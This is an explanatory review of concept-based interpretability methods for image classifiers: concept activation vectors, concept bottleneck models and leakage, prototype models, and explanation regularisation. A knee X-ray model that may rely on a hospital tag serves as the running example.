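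A network that can barely detect a screen door is unlikely to identify bathrooms by finding one. But the comparison probably favours the classes somewhat, because the researchers measured the scenes with a network trained to recognise them, and the concepts with a linear classifier added to a network trained for something else. They also tried features from a scene-trained network and found no significant difference.

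They also tested how many concepts people can handle. In an online study, 125 participants marked which concepts were present in an image and then chose which of four classes the model had predicted. With 8 concepts to check, participants found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 32 concepts, they found 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. Their accuracy at predicting the model's answer stayed between 63% and 65%, only slightly above the 60% accuracy of participants who saw only example images. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

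The researchers therefore recommend a limit of 32 concepts, whereas existing methods used hundreds or more. Their participants had little background in machine learning. An engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list in exchange for more complete coverage, but she seems less likely to be much better than the participants at spotting 32 concepts in every image.

### Better vectors

Some corrections change how the vector is calculated. A classifier's weights are chosen to separate two groups, so they may not point in the direction of the concept. Suppose one neuron responds to spurs plus the brightness of the film, and another responds to brightness alone. To detect spurs, a classifier subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's to cancel the brightness, giving a vector proportional to (1, −1). The TCAV score for this vector also includes the network's sensitivity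 to darker film. One correction instead uses the difference between the two groups' average activations. If average brightness is the same in both groups, this difference is proportional to (1, 0), the spur direction.

This difference of averages is often called a Pattern-CAV. *ConEx* (2026) uses it to build saliency maps for named concepts, citing earlier evidence that it is more robust to disturbance than a classifier. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the images instead of the average of the comparison images. This gives a shorter vector in the same direction, so the TCAV score does not change.

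A difference of averages includes anything that differs between the two groups. To isolate an unwanted cue, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the images from one class. To get a vector for the tag, the engineer should therefore compare tagged arthritis films with untagged arthritis films. If she compares tagged films with untagged films in general, most of the first group will have arthritis and most of the second will not, so the vector will also represent the disease.

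Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of an ordinary CAV comes from such accompanying features by comparing it with their probes trained without the target concept, for 148 everyday objects. For "horse", they trained the usual classifier, collected 50 images without horses that it had mistaken for horses, and trained a second classifier with those images as the positive examples. Across all the objects, the second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the actual object, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The two vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are often found in the same room.

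They then compared several ways of building a vector. They built one kind using outlines of the object, so its signal has to come from the right part of the image. They also made a "pooled" version of each kind, which gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears. They made the test harder by replacing each test image's background with a random one. The table gives accuracy, where 50% is chance, and the share of the positive signal that fell on the object.

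| Type of vector | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Signal on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Difference of averages, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outline, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The difference of averages does worst on random backgrounds, so robustness to noise does not protect against a proxy. Outlines help, but even the best vector reaches only 60.7%, and most of its signal still comes from outside the object. A horse pasted onto an unrelated scene could also confuse a network in other ways, which may explain some of the fall in accuracy. Outlines only work for concepts with a clear location, so they can't be used for something like the overall contrast of a film.

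### Turning a vector back into an image

Researchers can also generate an image to match the CAV instead of sorting existing images. The software starts with random pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the resulting activations closer to the vector's direction. In their original paper, Kim and colleagues produced recognisable knitted textures and corgis this way, and took them as evidence that CAVs reflect the intended concepts.

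Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the same technique to look for faults in concept vectors. The image they generated for an ordinary "car" vector appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road. These features became much fainter when they removed the part that the vector shared with the vector trained on car-free images. They found that generated images exposed such faults better than the top images in a sort, which gave only an overview.

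A further fault appeared only in maps of which parts of each image contributed to a vector's signal. The signal for "building" vectors often came from the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. An engineer would do well to try both generated images and maps, since a strange-looking generated image can be hard to interpret and a map shows only where the signal comes from.

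For X-rays, *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. The researchers train a CAV on these codes, add it to or subtract it from an X-ray's code, and rebuild the image with the concept exaggerated or reduced. If adding "bone spur" also darkened the tag, a viewer could see that the CAV had mixed the two. However, the CAV comes from the autoencoder, so the image shows what that network associates with the concept, which may differ from what the diagnostic network has learned.

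### Steadier scores

Even with a well-chosen vector, counting signs makes the TCAV score unstable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, consider a concept with almost no influence on a class. More example images bring the estimated sensitivity closer to zero, but random error still determines whether it is positive or negative. The sign for each film therefore remains nearly random however much data the engineer collects, and she most needs a reliable answer for borderline concepts like this one.

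Their remedy replaces each vote of 0 or 1 with Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve from 0 to 1 that equals 0.5 at zero, and α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 1, the three sensitivities in the example above, 0.4, −1.0 and 0.8, become 0.66, 0.16 and 0.79. Their average is 0.53, close to neutral, whereas the ordinary score was 0.67. As α grows, the result approaches the ordinary score.

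Assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of α that turns each vote into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With another value of α, a single CAV matches the average that people now get by splitting their examples among many CAVs, with no more variation. Their results suggest that an engineer with few examples should use them all to train one CAV.

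*GCAV* (2025) addresses disagreement between layers by building one global vector for the whole network. In a photo classifier, every concept tested had scored high for "zebra" at one layer. With the global vector, scores varied much less from layer to layer, but it is less clear that they were more accurate. If layers represent different parts of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, a single score may hide a difference the engineer should see.

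### Testing correlated concepts together

Ordinary CAVs treat each concept separately, so a concept can look important because it often occurs with one that is. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) analyses all the named concepts and the diagnosis together. The method finds combinations of concepts that vary along with the activations, then credits the variation to individual concepts, strongest first, so a weaker concept gets credit only for what the stronger ones have not explained. It also reports how much variation is left unexplained.

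Researchers tested their method by pasting a microscope-lens artefact into skin images. One test used a network trained without the artefact, which therefore could not have learned to rely on it for melanoma. The researchers varied how often the artefact accompanied melanoma in the audit images, up to a correlation of 0.94. At every correlation, their method gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The score from an ordinary probe rose with the correlation to as much as 12%, while the scores from CAVs stayed high and drifted. When the researchers trained networks with the artefact on more and more of the melanoma images, the importance their method gave it in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%.

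Here the fault was in the audit images, not the network. An engineer who tests the tag on films where it appears alongside arthritis could therefore wrongly conclude that a sound model is flawed.

Rane and colleagues tested their method on real brain scans, using a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy. They found that the network relied mainly on a person's sex, while an ordinary probe also pointed to body mass index and several other health measures. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance, which was consistent with their method's results.

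The data alone do not determine how to divide variation that concepts share, so giving it to the stronger concept is a convention. This reduces false alarms but could understate a weaker concept that the network does use. Like CAVs, the method detects only concepts encoded as directions, and only those on the list. If the engineer leaves the tag off her list, she may be able to infer from a large leftover share that something is missing, but she cannot identify it from that share.

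## Experiments on models built from named concepts

Concept activation vectors are used to look for a concept in a network that wasn't trained to recognise it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) instead has named concepts built into the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this older idea its modern form, and one of its two test cases was knee arthritis.

Radiologists had graded 36,369 knee X-rays for the severity of the arthritis, from 0 to 3, and for ten signs, including bone spurs, calcification and a narrowed joint space. The concept bottleneck model (CBM) was an ordinary network with one layer resized to ten neurons, each trained to match the grade for one sign. A small second network then predicted the severity from those ten numbers alone.

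A radiologist could read the ten numbers and see, for instance, that the model has found a spur. If she thinks the "spur" is a flaw in the film, she can replace the model's value with her own, and the second network recalculates the severity. However, the design doesn't guarantee that the value labelled "bone spur" depends on bone spurs.

### Training and correcting the model

Let *g* be the part that turns a film into concept values and *f* the part that turns those values into a severity. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

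- Independent training fits *g* to the films and their concept labels, and fits *f* to the true concept labels and the severity. The two parts meet only after training.
- Sequential training fits *g* in the same way but then fits *f* to the values *g* predicts, so *f* can adapt to the usual mistakes of *g*.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the error in severity plus λ times the error in the concepts. If λ is small, *g* can move its values away from the labels whenever this helps *f*.

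With all ten signs, the typical error in predicted severity (the root mean square error) was 0.435 for independent training and 0.418 for the other two training methods. An ordinary network without concepts had an error of 0.441, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The CBMs also predicted the signs more accurately than probes on the ordinary network did, with an average error of about 0.53, compared with 0.68 for the probes.

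The researchers intervened by copying the recorded grades into the model, one sign at a time and in a fixed order, without a radiologist taking part. Correcting two signs reduced the error in predicted severity from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, presumably because its second part had learned from true concept values. But a joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when corrected, because its concept values matched the labels less well.

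Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts make a model less likely to be misled by the background. They pasted birds of 200 species onto new scenes, giving each species its own kind of scene in training and a different one in testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the test birds wrong, and the concept bottleneck models (CBMs) got 48–50% wrong. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training. The engineer's bone-spur concept would lack this protection if both the spurs and the hospital's tag appear mainly on arthritic films. Koh and colleagues say that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and testing.

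### Where the concept signal comes from

A year later, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained CBMs on the same X-rays and bird photographs. They used three methods to draw saliency maps for individual bird concepts, from photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly. None of the maps for "leg color" highlighted the leg, and the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird.

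Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing saliency methods may not be suited to this task, so the maps could be wrong. They also suggest that independent training may be the only scheme that achieves the benefits claimed for CBMs. However, the independent model's maps missed the leg too. Independent training removes the pressure to encode extra information about the answer in a concept value, but it does not make a leg detector use the leg.

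In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem with saliency maps by blacking out one part of a bird at a time and measuring how much the concept values changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering the relevant part changed a value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an irrelevant part. In one example, the model could still predict the colour of a hidden tail, which the researchers think such models infer from the head or body.

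The labels probably explain much of this. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy bird labels by majority vote, so that every bird of a species got the same ones. A photograph therefore has a label for tail colour even when the tail is hidden. A network can predict that label perfectly by recognising the species and giving its usual tail colour, and the same applies to labels for the leg and the wing.

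Raman and colleagues also tried images without such correlations. Each position in an image held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, and every network learned the shapes perfectly. The researchers then searched for the changes to pixels outside a shape that would most alter the network's value for that shape. These changes moved the values by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. When they masked shapes instead, covering the relevant one moved the value by 0.50, and covering another moved it by only 0.05. The seven-layer network therefore used mostly the right region in ordinary conditions, but a deliberate search could still find changes elsewhere that distorted its values. The masking result seems more relevant to a hospital, where nobody is choosing pixels to alter the network's output.

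### Labels that separate the concepts

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested whether better labels can make a CBM use the right part of the image. They used generated images of three playing cards, and the model's task was to name the poker hand. Each card was a concept, labelled "present" only if the card was visible. When the researchers dealt the cards at random, 70–80% of the positive signal in the saliency maps for most concepts fell on the right card. In a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30–40%, close to the one-third expected if the signal were spread evenly across the cards.

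In another version, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only together, so the model could not learn to tell them apart from the data. The model used the wrong cards to predict most concepts, even though its concept accuracy was 99.99%, the highest of the three versions. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appeared in two types of hand, and the model located both correctly.

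These results are relevant to the doubt about saliency maps, because the maps highlighted the right card when the labels allowed the model to learn it. Furby and colleagues used a different saliency method for the cards than Margeloiu and colleagues used for the birds, so flaws in the bird maps could still explain part of what those maps showed. But the masking results for the birds support the same conclusion as the maps.

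The repair worked only partly on real chest X-rays. Furby and colleagues used a public collection of about 224,000 films, with 13 findings as the concepts. Software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present, so some labels were wrong. Even for the best-located findings, just under 40% of the positive signal fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. Some outlines cover only a small part of the film, so this result may be better than it sounds. In one example, the signal for "support devices" missed the outlined device, and the model also did not detect the device. When the researchers used only films with a single fixed combination of findings, the maps for the different findings looked much alike.

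They advise labelling each image separately, marking a concept as present only if it is visible, and avoiding concepts that always occur together. Raman and colleagues likewise found that concept values became more consistent as the training data included more combinations of concepts. The engineer can follow the labelling advice if radiologists have time to relabel her films. Avoiding concepts that always occur together is harder, because the signs of arthritis tend to develop together.

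### One concept at a time

A detector that responds to the right part of the image can still output information beyond the intended concept. To test for this, Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs that each used only one of the ten knee signs. They compared each CBM with a predictor that received the radiologists' grade for that sign. The table gives the error in predicted severity.

| Model | One sign, best to worst | All ten signs |
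|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True grades | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A concept value that contained only the sign's grade could hardly predict severity better than the true grade does. For the tenth sign, the true grade gave an error of 0.80, while the joint model's value gave 0.44, almost as low as the joint model's error with all ten signs. Joint training had evidently turned the value labelled as this sign's grade into something close to an estimate of severity.

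This was a severe test, because extra information helps a model most when it has only a single sign. With all ten signs, the joint model did no better than the sequential one, so the table doesn't show how much a full joint model leaks. The sequential and independent models also leaked some information. For the sixth sign, their errors were 0.61 and 0.65, compared with 0.70 using the true grade. This is probably because a predicted value can fall between two grades, which gives the second network more information than a whole number would.

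### Measuring leakage

Researchers define leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and the uncertainty about a fair coin toss is 1 bit. If *c* is the true concept, *ĉ* the model's value for it and *y* the final label, a concept leaks information about the label when

*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*)

A concept leaks information when the model's value for it contains more information about the label, or about another concept, than the concept's true value does.

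Suppose the engineer has 100 films of mild arthritis and 100 of severe arthritis, with spurs on 25 of the mild films and 75 of the severe ones. Before she looks at a film, her uncertainty about the severity is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a spur reduces it to 0.81 bits, so the true concept carries 0.19 bits. Now suppose the model gives "bone spur" a value of 0.05 on every film without a spur, 0.61 on mild films with one and 0.93 on severe films with one. She can tell the severity of all 100 films with spurs from the value. Her average uncertainty falls to 0.41 bits, so the value carries 0.59 bits, about 0.4 more than the true concept.

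If any value above 0.5 counts as "present", the model is right about spurs on all 200 films, and the usual check of concept accuracy detects no error. But if a radiologist confirms the spur on a mild film and correctly raises its value from 0.61 to 1, the second network may overestimate the severity, because it has learned that high values mean severe disease.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* turns the two kinds of leakage into scores between 0 and 1 by dividing the information by the total uncertainty. In one experiment, two models trained on generated 3D shapes both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the final label. When the researchers replaced every concept value with the true one, the first model was still always right, but the second was right only about a third of the time. The leakage scores were correctly higher for the second model.

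Leakage increased when training gave little weight to the concept labels, when the second network was too simple for the task, or when concept values could be more finely graded than the labels. It also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers removed concepts that the task needed. Giving more weight to the concept labels reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. The paper gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may encode signs of spread in its value for "tumour grade". A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too.

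In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring instead how much information about the label the predicted concepts add once all the true concepts are known. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together, then compare the two. If the spur value leaks only the width of the joint space, and that width is on the list of concepts, this measure counts no leakage about the label, whereas the score for the spur alone could. The estimates depend on the type of classifier, and some were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, so the engineer could use it to compare models but should be wary of the exact figure.

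### Accurate models with meaningless concepts

In some newer CBMs, the concept names make almost no difference to accuracy. To avoid the cost of labelling, their makers get a list of concepts from a language model, then use a model trained on images and text to score how well each image matches each concept. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of photographs correctly on a task with 100 classes.

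If a matrix *A* turns an image's list of activations *z* into concept values, and a matrix *B* turns those values into class scores, the scores are *BAz*. The product *BA* is itself a matrix, so with enough concepts the model can learn the same rule as an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step before the concept values, and accuracy with random strings fell by about 25 percentage points. This makes accuracy sensitive to the choice of concepts, but it doesn't show that each value matches its name. The researchers say their improved models still need testing for leakage.

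### The case for some leakage

Leakage can make concept values misleading, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, from June 2026, argues that removing all of it would make many CBMs useless. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model limited to the listed concepts cannot be more accurate than the list allows. The paper tests this on the bird photographs using 22 concepts instead of the usual 112. A strict, independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well.

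The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The additional values must contain all the information about the answer that is in the image but missing from the concepts (sufficiency). Each concept's contribution to the answer must also stay in the part of the model that an intervention changes (localisation). To encourage this, training penalises wrong answers after a full correction, which sets every named concept to its true value.

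The hybrid model trained this way also seemed to use the named concepts much as a strict one does. Of the five values with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in the two models, compared with 4.5 for two strict models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

This is a good argument for giving a model somewhere to put additional information, but the hybrid model can put it in separate, unnamed values, so the argument is a weaker defence of a spur value that is 0.61 in mild cases and 0.93 in severe ones. The unnamed values account for a gain of about 26 percentage points, and nobody reading the named concepts can tell what they represent. In the engineer's network, one of them could represent the hospital's tag. The paper accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but sets them aside as a problem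 of neural networks in general.

### Harm from partial corrections

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, one of whom wrote that defence, tested whether benign leakage is safe for people who correct the model. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* proves that it is not always safe. Replacing a wrong concept value with the true one can make the model's answers worse by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

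For example, suppose the spur detector misses spurs on films from an old scanner. An unnamed value records the scanner type, and the second network has learned to raise the severity for the old scanner to make up for the missed spurs. If a radiologist adds a missing spur, the unnamed value doesn't change, so the model counts the spur twice.

A radiologist will also rarely check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues tested how models perform as someone corrects concepts one at a time. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained hybrid models on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, the models did worse on average after all the concepts were corrected than before any were. The penalty from the June paper fixed this, but in 91.2% of the orders the model still did worse at some point than it had with no corrections.

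That figure counts any increase in the average error, however small. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that a full correction did to models without the penalty (0.0198). Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that makes the answer worse, reduced that average to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. Accuracy before any corrections stayed at about 78%. Harm was greater when the list of concepts left out more of what the task needed, which is also when the argument for leakage is strongest.

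The June paper claims that leakage need not prevent useful interventions, and this still holds for full corrections. But its two conditions and its penalty are not enough for the few corrections a busy radiologist is likely to make. The improved training may not be enough either, because the researchers corrected concepts in random order, whereas a radiologist would start with the signs that look wrong to her.

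### What a successful intervention proves

If the radiologist corrects the spur value and the severity estimate improves, that is evidence that the second part of the model responds to "bone spur" roughly as she would. It reveals very little about how the first part arrived at its own value, because her correction has replaced that value. In a strict CBM with all ten signs corrected, the film no longer affects the answer. A model whose spur detector relies on the hospital's tag would then give the same results as one whose detector relies on the bone, if both had the same second part.

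Interventions tend to help more when the detectors are worse, because a perfect detector leaves nothing to correct. Koh and colleagues reduced the error by correcting two signs, which showed both that the second part of the model could use true values well and that the first part had often been wrong about those signs.

According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, poor results after interventions reliably indicate leakage, but good results don't rule it out. Verghese and colleagues give a reason to qualify the claim about poor results. Correcting one of two related signs can create a combination that was absent from the second network's training data, which could make the answer worse even if the list of concepts is complete.

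Correcting a model's concepts can also improve its predictions even when the model detects those concepts poorly. Koh and colleagues substantially improved species identification on the bird photographs by correcting concepts, but a CBM trained on the same collection later did badly in Raman and colleagues' masking test.

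## Models that show their evidence and let people correct it

A radiologist who corrects a model's value for "bone spur" learns very little about where the value came from. Some newer designs show her the evidence for each concept, such as a crop from a training film or a marked region of the film she is reading. If the evidence for "bone spur" is the hospital's tag, she can reject it, and in some designs this changes the model as well as the answer.

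### From image parts to concepts

The prototype-grounded concept model, which Colamonaco and colleagues presented in April 2026, adds stored pictures to a concept bottleneck model (CBM). It would handle a knee X-ray in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts out parts of the film, such as the edge of the joint, and blanks everything else.
2. An encoder turns each part into a list of numbers, which the model compares with the lists for its prototypes.
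3. Each part takes on the concepts recorded for the prototypes it resembles.
4. A final network predicts the diagnosis from the concepts of all the parts.

The comparison gives each prototype *j* a probability of exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ), where *s*ⱼ is the part's similarity to that prototype. For example, three prototypes with similarities of 4, 2 and 1 have probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If their recorded values for "bone spur" are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20, the weighted average is 0.82. This is above 0.5, so the model reports a spur. It passes only "yes" to the final network, which prevents leakage through finer differences in the value.

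Halfway through training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real training image. It also calculates the prototype's list of numbers from its picture, so the list can't contain information that the picture lacks.

### Inspecting and editing the table

Colamonaco and colleagues call the table of prototypes and their concepts a concept alignment table. Each row holds one prototype's picture and the concepts the model assigns to it. To check "bone spur", the engineer collects every row marked with that concept. If there are two, the model's definition of a spur is "looks like picture 4 or picture 19". If picture 19 shows the hospital's tag, she can find the fault without having suspected it. With a concept activation vector, she would need to suspect the tag before she could build a vector for it.

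She can then edit the table in three ways. If a picture is useful but has the wrong concepts, she changes the entries in its row. If it shows something irrelevant, such as the tag, she removes the row. If the table lacks a typical kind of spur, she adds a picture of one, and the model calculates the picture's list of numbers and its concepts.

The researchers compared their design with an ordinary CBM on images of coloured digits, celebrities' faces and birds. The table gives the percentage correct for the concepts and for the final prediction. Concept accuracy is balanced, so the group of images with a concept counts as much as the group without it.

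| Images | Prototypes | Concepts, CBM | Concepts, with prototypes | Final prediction, CBM | Final prediction, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Faces | 120 | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Birds | 350 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

The prototypes therefore reduce accuracy somewhat on faces and hardly at all elsewhere. But the bird model skipped the first step. It treated the whole photograph as one part and started from numbers that another network had already extracted. So nobody could use its prototypes to check whether "wing pattern" depends on the wing, something ordinary CBMs had trouble with on these photographs. Adding prototypes tends to improve accuracy but gives a person more rows to inspect.

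To test editing, Colamonaco and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the 3s in the training data as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s, so some prototypes had the wrong digit in their row. On correctly labelled test images, removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting the prototypes' concepts instead of removing them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

The appendix describes how the errors were added, but not who or what chose the prototypes to correct. The paper reports no study in which outside people inspected the tables. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correcting the right rows repairs the model, but much weaker evidence that a person would find those rows, especially on X-rays, where a faint spur is harder to recognise than the difference between a 3 and a 1.

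### Whether the model and a person see the same similarity

"Looks like picture 19" is a useful definition only if the model and the person judge similarity the same way. The model compares lists of numbers, so a film could match a picture of a spur because both have the same contrast. The row would look correct, and the engineer would have no reason to remove it.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in ProtoPNet, a 2019 design that compares patches of an image with prototypes for each class, without named concepts. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) changed test images too slightly for people to notice, and ProtoPNet then matched its prototypes to arbitrary parts of the image. They also found that saving images as JPEG files could sharply lower the patches' similarity scores, even though the patches looked the same to a person. The JPEG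 result is more worrying for a hospital, because clinics may store their films in different formats.

Even the crop a person sees can be misleading. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) points out that the score at one position may depend on the entire image, so the cause of a match can lie outside the crop. Colamonaco and colleagues avoid this by cutting an image into parts and blanking the pixels outside each one so they cannot affect the comparison, although a part can still match for the wrong reason.

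In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the image region a model had matched to it. They recruited 950 online participants, 50 for each of 19 studies of several explanation methods. One of the models was ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the image contains a given prototype. Its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.06 with people's ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

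For ProtoPNet, neither of two rank correlations was statistically significant, but the reported values imply that each calculation used only about ten points, so it could easily have missed a real relationship. The participants were also not bird experts, and an expert might notice similarities that they did not. Still, the prototypes did little to expose errors, since participants believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions after seeing the matches.

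Other studies tested whether the prototypes made sense to people. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people judged prototypes of ordinary objects and found only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) collected human judgements on 1,156 pairs of matches from several methods. People found the matches from later prototype methods less convincing than ProtoPNet's, except for those from TesNet.

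Newer designs do better on some of these measures. For *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants rated the consistency of the image patches that most strongly activated each prototype, and they gave the new method significantly higher ratings than two rivals. However, patches that match less strongly also affect predictions and could show something else. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) addresses inconsistent prototypes by grouping their patches and splitting any prototype that covers several concepts. Its user studies had 54 participants.

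In *ProtoSSL* (2026), evaluators who compared prototypes for heart tracings preferred those from a slightly less accurate model, apparently because they showed the diagnostic pattern more clearly. A clear prototype is easier to read, but the model could still be matching new tracings to it by some other feature.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of the field, describes the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved. The gap may be smaller in the 2026 concept model, because its training rewards matches that both resemble the prototype's picture and give the correct concept labels, but Colamonaco and colleagues have not measured it. They could do so by showing radiologists the matched parts without the model's scores and asking them to rate the similarity.

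### Evidence in medical images

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, locate a concept by changing it. Their CBM predicts concepts from a code that an image generator can turn back into a picture. As in the autoencoder experiment on X-rays, the software shifts the code along a concept's direction, rebuilds the image, and subtracts the unshifted version. The pixels that differ show where the concept is in the image.

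A large shift can change related features, and a small one may change almost nothing visible. Fang and colleagues therefore try a range of shift sizes, keep roughly the 5% of pixels that change most at each size, and mark the pixels that appear in at least five of the resulting maps.

Their model predicted concepts about as well as earlier ones. Its average F1 score was 63% on skin images, the same as a model trained with labels for where each concept appears, and 39% on chest X-rays, the same as an ordinary CBM. The design's main purpose is to show where the evidence is, but they offer only example pictures of this. They report no test with doctors and no score for location, although the skin images came with annotations showing where the concepts were. The pictures look more precise than those from rival methods, but a few examples can't show how often the model locates the evidence correctly.

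*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model with an atlas of 1,400 prototypes, 100 for each of 14 concepts. The model compares every prototype with every region of a new film and predicts the disease from the highest similarity scores. For films with tuberculosis, the researchers checked whether the point most similar to the most influential prototype fell inside the area marked as diseased. It did in 60.9% of cases, compared with 55.1% for a concept bottleneck model (CBM) and 8.8% for ProtoPNet.

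A doctor then reviewed the atlas and discarded prototypes that looked irrelevant. The atlas shrank by only 14 prototypes, but the share of correct locations rose to 79.5%. The F1 score for diagnosis fell slightly, from 94.4 to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suggest that some of the original model's accuracy may have come from shortcuts. This is plausible, because a model that drops shortcuts will score lower on a test set that contains them. Confirming it would require films from another hospital.

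Doctors can also correct the model while reading a film. If a doctor rejects a concept, the model sets all of that concept's similarity scores to zero. She can also draw boxes around regions to use or ignore. The model multiplies the scores by 1 in regions to use, by 0 in regions to ignore and by 0.2 elsewhere, then takes the highest result. Suppose a tag scores 0.9, a suspicious patch of lung 0.6 and a rib 0.8. If she marks the tag as irrelevant and the lung patch as important, the tag's score drops to 0, the lung patch's stays at 0.6 and the rib's drops to 0.16, so the model uses the lung patch's score instead of the tag's.

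A medical student and a non-expert tried these corrections on films where the model rated its top two diagnoses nearly equally likely. The student raised the F1 score from 94.4 to 94.7 by drawing boxes, to 95.1 by rejecting concepts, and to 94.9 by doing both. The non-expert's boxes raised it to 94.5. With only one student and one non-expert, and such small differences, the ranking could easily be due to chance. The gains also may not justify the extra work for a busy radiologist.

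### Correcting explanations during training

Drawing a box helps with one film, but the model will make the same mistake on the next. An older approach changes the model by penalising wrong explanations while it trains. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes a model for deciding which pneumonia patients most needed care. The model learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor who knows this would want to forbid the model from treating asthma as a sign of lower risk.

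Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such instructions into a penalty. A person marks the parts of an input that should not matter, for example by setting a mask *A* to 1 on the pixels of the tag and to 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises

error in the answers + λ Σ (*A*ᵢ × ∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ)²

where *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i* and *L* is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The penalty grows if a small change to a forbidden pixel would change the prediction. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

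The usual way to choose a number like λ, checking accuracy on held-out data, doesn't work here because the held-out films carry the tag too, so a model that uses the tag would score better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the error and the penalty are about the same size. If λ is much too high, the model does no better than guessing.

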